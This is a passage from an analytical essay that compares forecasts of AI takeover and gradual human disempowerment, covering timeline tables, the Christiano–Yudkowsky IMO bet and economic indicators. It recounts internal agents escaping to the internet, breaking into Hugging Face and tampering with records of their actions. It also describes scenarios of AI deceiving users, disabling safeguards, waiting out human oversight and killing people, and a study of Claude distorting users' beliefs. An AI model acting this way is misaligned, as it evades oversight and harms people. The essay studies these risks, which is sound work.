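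Other evidence supports the slow-takeover accounts. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work (*Our latest work*, November 2026). None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index. Models that can't yet replace the staff of a small research group are unlikely to be running an AI company without people.

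### When a small lead is enough

Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) was an early argument that someone could gain a decisive strategic advantage without the sudden takeoff that people often assume is necessary. Kokotajlo made a more detailed case in 2019, starting from Christiano's own expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster.

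He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year technological lead has often been enough to defeat everyone else. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have overpowered the world of 1910. One reader objected that Germany's army would soon have collapsed in 1910, because the world couldn't yet have supplied the goods it depended on. But if thirty years is about right, and technology advances ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

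The leader could stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. Spying might not close the gap in time. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. He had treated a lead in discoveries as if it were a lead in time. Suppose AI companies make 100 discoveries a year and the leader is 50 ahead, which is a lead of six months. If progress speeds up tenfold, a rival can make those 50 discoveries in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need 500 secret discoveries. If nine tenths of what the leader learns comes from published work, its rivals learn most of the same things, and its lead in time shrinks.

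The argument is somewhat stronger if companies publish very little. Two companies that keep everything secret and speed up in the same way will stay the same number of months apart, but each month will contain more progress. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times as fast, four months would contain more than three years of progress at today's pace. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in skill between AI companies could turn into large differences in power.

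Christiano answered in 2019 that a company needs chips, energy and equipment, and that firms that traded their technology for these things would grow much faster than a firm that hoarded its discoveries for its own use. Another reader pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. But a company that sells its AI to everyone also spreads it through the economy, which the slow accounts expect to happen first.

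Christiano accepted that a major country might get far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and persuasion. But unless the company's AI was misaligned, a few people would then be in charge, at least at first.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Companies might also keep their best models to themselves, which would give the economy no chance to adapt to them. Greenblatt gave a financial reason for this in 2025. He guessed that OpenAI was using about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, a quarter for big training runs and half for experiments. If AIs that do research became valuable enough, a company might use a fifth of its computing power to run them, three fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, which would leave almost nothing for customers. AI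 would become more expensive, and automation elsewhere might stall or even reverse.

Safety is another reason. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

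Anthropic is right about that. Chan and colleagues describe an incident involving about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly on its own. The agents coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. They caused harm outside OpenAI without any customer using them. An AI that does research can also affect how its successors turn out, which a chatbot answering customers' questions usually can't.

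Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. The wait gives staff some time to examine a model before it helps build the next one, but it does very little to help the rest of the world catch up. If the pause on releases lasted six months, Anthropic could spend more than five months doing research with a model the public didn't have.

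Proponents of a slow takeover can reasonably answer that few companies can afford to stop selling their models. Customers help pay for the chips, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow growth in revenue and computing power. A company that stopped selling could also lose its customers to a rival that released a slightly weaker model. Firms would keep adapting to the models they could buy, so keeping models internal would delay adoption more than prevent it.

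The effect of such a delay depends on the pace of research. At today's pace, people outside the laboratories can still have a fair idea of what is coming if public models are six months behind. If research has become ten times as fast, the same delay leaves them preparing for AI that is five years out of date by today's standards. They might not know which situation they are in. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their new models internally first, and that existing reporting rules either don't cover this use properly or don't specify what companies should report. People could then think they were at the start of a long interval when it was nearly over.

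### Catastrophe with no single cause

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, used to expect something like Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he describes the kind of disaster he now thinks is most likely if things go badly. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives between six months and three years after AI that can replace most knowledge workers. No company gains a decisive lead before then, and at least three stay within six months of one another, partly because researchers change jobs and details of new methods leak.

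The AI in this scenario is aligned well enough to be extremely useful. It sometimes deceives its users or tries to switch off its safeguards, but companies catch many of these attempts, and its benefits clearly outweigh the harm. Nobody has a reliable way to align the next generation. Governments know that something terrible could happen, but they have no detailed plan, and it isn't clear whether the companies or the armed forces are in charge.

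Several dangers then grow at the same time. Fear of falling behind could start a war. A country or a malicious group could use AI to cause mass harm. A company could seize power, a government could do the same, or AI could take control from all of them. If each of these five dangers had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 41%. Protecting against one danger could also make another worse. A government that took over an AI company to stop it from seizing power would gain the means to seize power itself, and its rivals might attack before it did.

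Unlike Yudkowsky's scenario, Hobbhahn's has no sudden leap by a single system. It also differs from Christiano's late revolt, because a war or coup could come before people depended on AI for most critical work. Only one of the five dangers is an AI takeover, but the others could lead to one. A country losing a war, for instance, would have a strong reason to put AI in charge of its weapons and little time to test it.

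Hobbhahn admits that the scenario is unsatisfying, because it doesn't tell anyone which danger to work on. It is also hard to refute as a whole, since almost any disaster in those years would fit, but some of its assumptions are easier to check. Events would depart from his scenario if one company pulled a year ahead of the rest, or if governments agreed on a joint slowdown and enforced it.

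## How long each account says it takes

Few writers who expect people to lose control to AI estimate how long it will take, and their estimates start and end at different events. Without adjusting for those differences, the estimates range from nine months to eighty years.

In April 2023, Christiano published probabilities for several kinds of disaster, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns into diagrams. That October, he gave figures for timing on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Critch gave dates in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), an essay on why he started a medical company. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) describes a world in which the arrival of superintelligence goes unusually well but nobody fully solves alignment.

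The table includes two scenarios from 2025 for contrast. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published that April, follows a race between the United States and China month by month. The figures here come from its "race" ending, because people keep control in the other one. The second scenario is from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The table also has two of Alexander's estimates, one from his 2026 list of opinions on Astral Codex Ten and one from a 2023 essay there, which he wrote with Kokotajlo's help.

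| Account | Starts with | Ends with | Length | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete | AI takeover | Almost all the risk within 10 years | Technology changes very fast once AI can do the work |
| Christiano, October 2023 | AI that does human jobs | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | About 2 years | AI speeds up research, though chips and electricity may hold it back |
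| Alexander, 2023 | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI so far ahead that people hardly matter | 3 to 4 years | Progress follows Davidson's model |
| Critch, 2024 | AGI, probably by the end of 2029 | People have gradually ceded control | Mostly between 2030 and 2040 | AI-run industries can sustain one another without people |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI that outperforms the best programmers, March 2027 | Last month in which people could plausibly keep control, December 2027 | 9 months | AI automates AI research |
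| *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff*, 2025 | A smooth takeoff with fairly nice AI | Most biological humans have died | 10 to 80 years | Selection favours AI that grabs resources |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A company finishes training an AI called Sable | Human extinction | No forecast | The scenario is one illustration among many |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Point of no return | 25% chance of under 3 years, 50% of under 10, 75% of under 50 | AI has to become superhuman and also spread |

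### What Christiano's percentages say about timing

In April 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 percentage points cover takeovers by AI that humans build, including any takeover before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete. The other 7 cover cases in which that AI doesn't take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover follows.

Christiano divides takeovers mainly by who built the AI, so his 15 and 7 points don't correspond exactly to takeovers before and after human labour becomes obsolete. The 15 points include any takeover before that moment and may include some after it, while the 7 points cover only later takeovers. At least about a third of the risk therefore falls after AI can replace human labour, and up to about two thirds could fall before.

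His other figure is a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 22% for AI takeover makes up less than half of this. The rest is 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other lasting damage, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia.

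Since the ten-year total includes all 22 points, Christiano was counting practically every takeover as happening within those ten years. When a reader asked, he confirmed this, though he said his views weren't precise enough to separate out later takeovers. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day, so he might call the same risk 33% one day and 66% another. The numbers are good evidence that he didn't expect people to live alongside such AI for decades before losing control, but they give little indication of whether he expected a takeover in the first year or the ninth.

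Christiano implied a shorter period in his October interview. He gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy. He said this would probably require AI to be doing human jobs within three or four years, leaving two or three years for everything else. When Patel remarked on the short gap, Christiano replied that a couple of years was perhaps a long estimate compared with those of other podcast guests. He thought the remaining time would be more like weeks or months once AI could do literally all human cognitive work.

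AI with that much industrial capacity could easily overpower people, so if it hadn't by then, it would be because it didn't want to.

In the same interview, Christiano said that in the typical bad outcome, people spend "a fair amount of time" understanding less and less of what is happening, and then the failure itself is probably abrupt. If only two years separate AI that does human jobs from AI that could build a Dyson sphere, the slow part must either be quite short or begin while people still do much of the work.

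### Years between losing control and dying

The race ending of *AI 2027* also has an AI economy, but only after people have lost control. In March 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has AI that can do the coding work of its best engineer faster and more cheaply. By December its AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and people have lost their last plausible chance to decide their own future. The company releases this AI to the public only in 2028. The economy then grows extremely fast, the government looks after people who lose their jobs, and by the end of the year factories are making a million robots a month. In mid-2030 the AI kills most people with biological weapons.

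People living through this scenario would see AI run much of the economy for about two years before anything terrible happened, as in the slow accounts. Unlike in those accounts, they could not use that time to change the outcome. The date when they lose control is debatable. In December 2027 the AI decides against an open coup because people could still probably "pull the plug" if they tried, and it chooses to win officials over with good advice instead. If officials might have changed their minds in early 2028, the loss of control could reasonably be dated some months later.

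The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. If the later stages also ran at that speed, the nine months would become twelve, and people would lose control around the middle of 2028.

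That last step is uncertain, because the delay so far may not carry over to a period when AI does the research. The mid-2026 update also added the time companies need to retrain AI with new methods to the group's model, which made takeoff somewhat slower. All these forecasts assume that companies and governments move as fast as technically feasible.

Critch also expects people to lose control years before they die. He gives a 35% chance that humanity goes extinct because it loses control of one of the first AGI systems. Of those 35 points, 28 are for losing control before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He gives another 50% chance that people survive this stage but then gradually cede control. Of those 50 points, 40 are for ceding control between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. His figures imply that people who survive the first stage have a 77% chance of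 succumbing to the second (50 of the remaining 65 points).

His gradual route leads to a self-sufficient machine economy like the production web in his 2021 story. This route depends on what he calls successionism, the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement. He expects 1% to 10% of people to willingly tolerate this replacement and gain power from it. Some would tolerate it because they dislike humanity, and others because they care more about their own goals. Making AI obedient would not protect humanity, because the AI would obey these people too.

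Critch bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and he thinks as many as one AI developer in ten may feel this way. That is worrying if true, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a few per cent of the population could override everyone else. He gives a fuller explanation of why people might cede control than of why they would do it within ten years.

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't a prediction, and events could go many other ways, according to *Resources for Part II* on the book's website. SuperSummary's study guide of the same name says the story begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the story later includes a pandemic that comes in several waves.

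One of those ways is close to Christiano's late revolt. *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the book's website, describes a world where things are mostly fine until, on an ordinary day, AI systems become able to cut people out by acting together. That could happen after a long or a short period of using AI, so by 2025 the best-known defender of sudden takeover was not ruling out a late one.

### How selection could turn nice AI against people

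*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* starts from much more hopeful assumptions. It assumes that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, that researchers learn a lot from experiments on AI near human level, that defensive systems stop any AI that tries to improve itself explosively, and that an agreement protects the Earth. Even so, the post's author guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. Some might have their minds copied into computers, perhaps not entirely by choice. The author calls both the 80-year figure and the hopeful assumptions very unrealistic.

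The argument, which draws on Hanson, starts from the premise that people and AI systems can easily copy and modify digital minds. Some of these minds will want to take as many resources as they can, and so will their copies. At first there is plenty for everyone, because much of the solar system is unclaimed. When that runs out, the lineages that took the most have the most power, and they can grow further only by taking from others. Humans are slow and weak by comparison, and they live on a planet full of useful material.

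An invented example shows why this could happen quickly. Suppose one mind in a thousand is grabby, and grabby minds leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest. They would make up half of all minds after about 72 generations. That would take 1,800 years with human generations of 25 years, but 72 years if a generation of digital minds lasts a year, and six years if it lasts a month.

The weak point is the 10% advantage. AI systems that could inspect one another might refuse to trade with grabby minds, or switch them off, which would make grabbiness a handicap. Digital minds can also copy their goals exactly, which parents can't do with children, so nice AI could make its descendants nice. According to the post, superintelligent AI systems could probably agree to stop the selection, and this would solve the problem. But they would have to act while the systems that care about such things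 are still dominant, and a delay of even a year might be too long.

It also assumes that no single authority or coalition is in charge, and this assumption matters more than the speed of copying. If several rival powers distrust each other, each has a reason to tolerate its own grabby minds. On this argument, a balance between such powers seems unlikely to protect people indefinitely. But the author calls the figure of 10 to 80 years a guess, and doesn't calculate it from growth rates or anything else.

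### Moving the start to human-level AI

Some of these differences disappear if the estimates all start at human-level AI and separate the loss of control from people's deaths. In *AI 2027*, human-level AI arrives between July 2027, when the company announces AGI, and December. The figures below for Critch assume that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2029.

| Account | From human-level AI to loss of control | From human-level AI to deaths |
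|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 0 to 5 months | About 3 years |
| Christiano | Almost always within about 10 years, perhaps much sooner | Most people die within about 10 years in half of takeovers |
| Critch, gradual route | About 1 to 13 years | About 11 to 23 years until the last deaths |
| Alexander, 2026 | Even chance of under 10 years | Not given |
| *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* | Not given, but before most of the deaths | Roughly 10 to 80 years |

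The original figures, nine months and eighty years, differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but the eighty years is the time until most people die. For the loss of control, the figures are at most five months and a median of ten years, which differ by a factor of 24. No choice of starting point will remove this still large disagreement.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI can improve and spread. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics expect takeoff to last decades because they think bottlenecks will slow both. *AI 2027* disputes the claim about improvement, arguing that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips.

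Christiano told Patel that he was about 50–50 on whether a software-only intelligence explosion was possible. He guessed that Carl Shulman, a researcher who expects a very fast takeoff, would give about a 60% chance to something that Christiano would give 20% or 30%.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027* but now gives later dates. His median estimate is four years from AGI to AI that is smarter than top human geniuses in most fields. He expects AI to need about ten years to take over half of knowledge work, so genius-level AI usually arrives before ordinary human-level AI has finished spreading. He thinks the point of no return probably requires either widely deployed superhuman AI or much stronger AI with less deployment. Superhumanly persuasive AI might reach that point sooner.

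He also gives a one-in-four chance that the point of no return comes more than fifty years after AGI, if at all. Of these estimates, only his gives a definite and sizeable probability to decades of human control. He is estimating when AI could eliminate people if it wanted to, so a takeover might come later or never happen.

If the starting point is wide deployment instead, the accounts differ on whether deployment or loss of control comes first. In *AI 2027*, people lose control first. In the future Alexander considers most likely, the two happen around the same time or a few years apart. In Critch's gradual route, people lose control by handing industry to AI. In Christiano's typical bad outcome, AI runs companies and armed forces before it takes over, but he doesn't say for how long. He may not think this deployment affects the takeover date much. He told Patel that Yudkowsky avoids talking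 about killer robots because, without them, something crazy would still happen about four months later. This fits one reading of Christiano's 2022 remark, in which keeping AI away from weapons would delay a coup by less than a year.

### A century in six months

These intervals are in calendar time, which understates how much could happen if AI thinks much faster than people. In *AI 2027*, the company is running 300,000 copies of its best AI at about fifty times human speed by September 2027, so a week for the staff is nearly a year for the AI. By mid-2028, a century has passed for the AI in six months, which is two hundred times human speed.

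Even at fifty times human speed, an AI would get about 21 years of thinking time in five months, a century in two years, and five centuries in ten years. It would have 25 years to prepare for a new rule that took a government six months to write, and a century between elections to the US House of Representatives.

Christiano told Patel that people would naturally want several generations to decide whether to hand the future to machines, but that companies are likely to develop the technology within years. He would like AI that leaves the decision open, and thinks nobody should build AI that forces people to decide that quickly.

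In a 2023 essay, Alexander compares the contest between people and AI to the one between Native Americans and Europeans. A leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and the other side would then turn to the French. Eventually Europeans owned the whole country, although everyone could see it happening. That took centuries, but Alexander expects the AI version to take three or four years. Officials who made the first bargain might still be in office when the last one took effect, and they would have hardly any time to learn from the results.

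Thinking time can also exaggerate how much changes. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast in June 2027, but overall progress is only about five times as fast because the supply of computing power grows at its usual rate. Construction wouldn't speed up to match either. If a factory takes nine months to build, two years is only long enough to build two in a row.

A takeover through hacking or persuasion could happen very quickly, while one that needed millions of robots would probably take years. The official summary of *AI 2027* combines the two, describing an AI that persuades people to deploy it ever more widely, then waits until it has enough robots before killing anyone.

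## What each side would count as evidence, and what has been observed

Nobody can check these forecasts directly until people have lost control, which would be too late for the answer to be of much use. In their 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for disagreements that events would settle earlier, but found few. Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Someone who believed either story would forecast next year by extending current trends.

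Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky was reluctant to give numbers because he thinks a trend may continue or break without much warning. Christiano fairly complained that this made Yudkowsky's view hard to test. Someone who says only that a trend might break can't be badly wrong, so they shouldn't claim much credit when one does. The exchange and later discussions still contain several usable tests.

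| Test | Would favour Christiano | Would favour Yudkowsky | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Grows normally until people lose control | Normal growth, with people still in control |
| Growth above 10% a year because of automation | Four such years in a row before 2045 | None before the end, or one sudden leap | No such year |
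| AI wins gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Investment in AI | Reaches trillions of dollars | Stays far lower | More than $3 trillion in commitments |
| Income from AI products | Starts small and grows steadily | Leaps or stagnates | Started small, then grew much faster than Christiano guessed |
| AI ability | Climbs gradually through the human range | Leaps from well below people to well above them | Mostly gradual on a combined index |

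### A gold medal in July 2025

The bet with the clearest result was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six problems. Christiano had been there in 2008, and at first he thought a gold medal for AI was well over five years away. The forecasting site Metaculus gave it about an 8% chance by 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled that to about 16%. Christiano then looked through past papers, saw that solving four problems is sometimes enough for gold, and raised his estimate from 4% to 8%.

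In February 2022, Christiano set out the final terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, counting only AIs built before the contest they were tested on. Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

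Yudkowsky had more to gain from these odds. A gold medal was twice as likely on his estimate as on Christiano's, while no gold medal was only about 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's estimate as on his (92% against 84%). Christiano first wrote that if AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

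Before the contest took place, he wrote in a comment on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics had been faster than he expected, near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He also thought that he had overestimated the difficulty of a task he knew well, and that he had kept his final estimate too low because he wanted to stay consistent.

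In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly enough for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, the hardest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), says the outcome wasn't entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem. But Yudkowsky won on the main question. Christiano confirmed the result, according to a reader's comment under his post, and Manifold settled the market on 9 December 2025.

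Christiano had said in advance that if AI won a gold medal, he would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would raise both by less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That weaker result is what happened, so by his rule, his chance of a hard takeoff should have ended up between 30% and 50%.

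The bet is better evidence of how fast AI was improving than of whether it improved smoothly. In July 2021, the median forecast for a first gold medal was 2043. It moved to 2029 a year later, then to 2028 and 2026. Google's AI had already scored 28 points in 2024, with more time than the contestants get. People who followed the field therefore had about a year's clear warning, although prediction-market odds were still against gold in 2025.

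Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal showed little new ability. Two months earlier, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad, and older models seemed close to doing so. The third problem at the 2025 contest was also unusually easy, and over 15% of contestants solved it. Mowshowitz is more impressed, mainly because both companies used general-purpose language models without outside tools. Christiano had thought a traditional theorem prover was more likely to win.

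Christiano had warned that the bet wouldn't test his central claim, that progress is smooth in fields where many people spend a lot of money. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. This is a fair excuse for missing the date, but it became weaker when general-purpose models won the medal, because companies were already spending billions on them.

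### The doubling that would have to start now

World output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026), Axios reported that the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3%. At that rate, an economy would take more than sixteen years to double. One quarter's growth in one rich country is a poor guide to world growth over several years.

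AI contributed to that growth, but largely through construction. The government raised its estimate for the quarter partly because of AI-related business investment and partly because of higher consumer spending. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it later does anything useful. These figures are therefore better evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable than that AI already does much of the country's work.

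In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a bet on a lower threshold. He gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045, as long as he and Yudkowsky both felt that automation was the cause. Four years at 10% would raise output by 46%, well short of a doubling. Yudkowsky would win if the end came to seem too close to allow four more years of progress, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

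Christiano admitted that these terms were unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. But the two agreed on how to read the evidence. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that 10% growth was consistent with his model, but that if AI clearly caused it, it would look like the start of Christiano's story.

A commenter on the 2021 exchange pointed out that the test depends on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, the commenter argued, Christiano's view implies that the world economy doubles over the four years from 2025 to 2028 and doubles again during 2029. Nearly half of the four-year period has now passed. If output grew by about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double on time, far above any rate on record.

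On this reading, human-level AI by 2030 is now almost impossible to reconcile with a slow takeoff. The commenter recalled Christiano saying something similar, that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years. This may help explain the second-hand report that he now gives slow takeoff only a 40% chance. He could have lowered his estimate because he expects AI sooner, without changing his mind about how technology spreads.

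The commenter's reading is stricter than Christiano's definition, though, because the definition doesn't mention human-level AI. Suppose human-level AI arrived in 2030 and firms needed several years to put it to work. Output might then double from 2031 through 2034, and double again in 2035. This would meet the definition of a slow takeoff, but it wouldn't match the world Christiano described in 2018, where weaker AI transforms the economy before the most powerful systems arrive.

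In a later discussion, another participant argued that takeoff hasn't begun. They said world output hasn't doubled and AI has had no discernible effect on it, so there has been little chance to learn whether takeoff will be slow. Someone replied that takeoff has begun in an unexpected form, with AI that is better than most people at some work and much worse at other work. The first participant answered that if takeoff is under way and the world has changed so little, it would be what Christiano called fast.

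The first participant seems right on both points. Ordinary growth in 2026 is strong evidence against slow takeoff only if human-level AI is a few years away. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 would expect ordinary growth in 2026 anyway.

### Money came early, and ability rose fairly steadily

Christiano's most successful forecast so far may be the one about investment. In 2021 he expected spending on AI research and hardware to reach trillions of dollars before the end, probably with revenues in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. According to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026. Some of the money is for unrelated items, some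 of the leases run for up to 30 years, and AI revenues are still far below the trillions. Even so, this is much closer to what Christiano described.

His guess about income was far too low. He thought that Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double that every year. Five doublings from $10 million come to $320 million. If just a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from programming, Anthropic alone would be earning $6.8 billion a year from it, about twenty times as much.

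But AI income came from a long series of assistants, each somewhat more useful than the last, much as Christiano had expected. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Since almost no outcome would have counted against his view, this one is only weak evidence for it.

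Christiano's predictions about competition were less accurate. He expected rivals to erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips, and he was willing to bet that its shares would do worse than those of TSMC, which manufactures the chips. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose several times as much as TSMC's. A company can evidently stay ahead for years while rich competitors try to catch up, which gives some support to worries about a decisive strategic advantage.

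Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch AI soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The gain was above trend but far smaller than the leap that Yudkowsky's story eventually requires, and no company has a large lead.

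An index that merges many benchmarks will tend to look smooth even if particular abilities arrive suddenly. People made this objection in 2021 about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. Its skill at predicting text roughly followed an existing trend, but hardly anyone had forecast which useful abilities would appear at that level. The ability to escape from a secure computer system might also arrive unforeseen, even if forecasts of the overall trend were correct.

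The steady index supports Christiano's claim that AI improves gradually, but it doesn't measure how close AI is to being able to overpower people. It also doesn't cover the period that matters most to Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that he was more confident about what happens after AI becomes far more capable than about the turbulent years before.

### Four things that almost nobody counts

Gradual disempowerment should be easier to track than a sudden takeover because it happens in institutions that already publish a lot about themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several indicators, but existing statistics don't fit them well.

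| Indicator | Does anyone measure it? | Nearest available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of economic output | Not directly | AI companies' revenue and investment |
| Share of corporate decisions that AI makes | Not across the economy | A few companies' estimates of their own work |
| Complexity of law | Partly | Length of statutes and number of cross-references |
| Use of AI in security forces | No regular public count | Contracts and official announcements |

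National accounts include what a bank pays for AI, but they don't separate the loans that AI approved from those that people approved. The bank's own records could also be misleading. If a manager signs off on 1,000 AI recommendations and changes three of them, the files will show 1,000 human decisions. It would be more useful to publish how often people overrule the AI and whether they turn out to be right.

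Word counts are weak evidence that AI is making laws harder to understand, because laws were growing longer well before anyone used AI to write them. A better test would be to ask lawyers ordinary questions about a new law and count how many they could answer without AI. If the share fell from 80% to 20% over ten years, citizens would have lost something important even if laws hadn't grown longer.

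For security forces, the number of AI systems matters less than what a government could do if its soldiers and police refused to act. An army that uses AI for all its paperwork might still need 100,000 people to occupy a city, while one that uses much less AI but has enough armed drones might need only 500. Only in the second case would the government no longer need the consent of most of its soldiers. Governments have good reasons to keep such details secret.

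### Pay falls below half of income

Labour's share of income is one statistic that bears on the economic part of the argument. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In its early stages, relative disempowerment would look like a falling labour share alongside strong growth.

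A falling labour share could also have other causes. Gross domestic income includes the wear and tear on equipment, so buying more computers that soon need replacing will lower the labour share even if AI replaces nobody. It also includes customs duties, so higher tariffs can reduce the share. High profits and workers' weak bargaining power would have the same effect. The figure also leaves out much of what self-employed people earn, which is one reason it is lower than the 60% or so that economists often give for labour's share of national income.

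How fast the share falls will be more informative than its level, because a share just below 50% could be falling slowly or quickly. It would take nearly eighty years to reach 10% if it lost half a percentage point a year, but about seven if it halved every three years.

Productivity data show less sign of mass automation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale without reducing output, productivity should be rising faster.

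But modest effects would be easy to miss. Suppose a quarter of workers used AI to do the same work in 10% less time. Overall output per hour would rise by about 2.6%, or less than one percentage point a year if the change took three years. Better equipment, a change in the mix of industries, or firms keeping fewer spare staff could each mask an effect of that size or produce a similar one.

### A week of conversations with Claude

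*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study that shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked for disempowerment in individual lives by examining about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To avoid reading private messages themselves, the researchers had AI classifiers rate how far each conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions.

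About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, for example when Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgments, as when Claude declared whether a user's partner was a bad person. It was about one in 6,000 for actions, as when users had Claude write entire messages to people close to them and then apparently sent these word for word.

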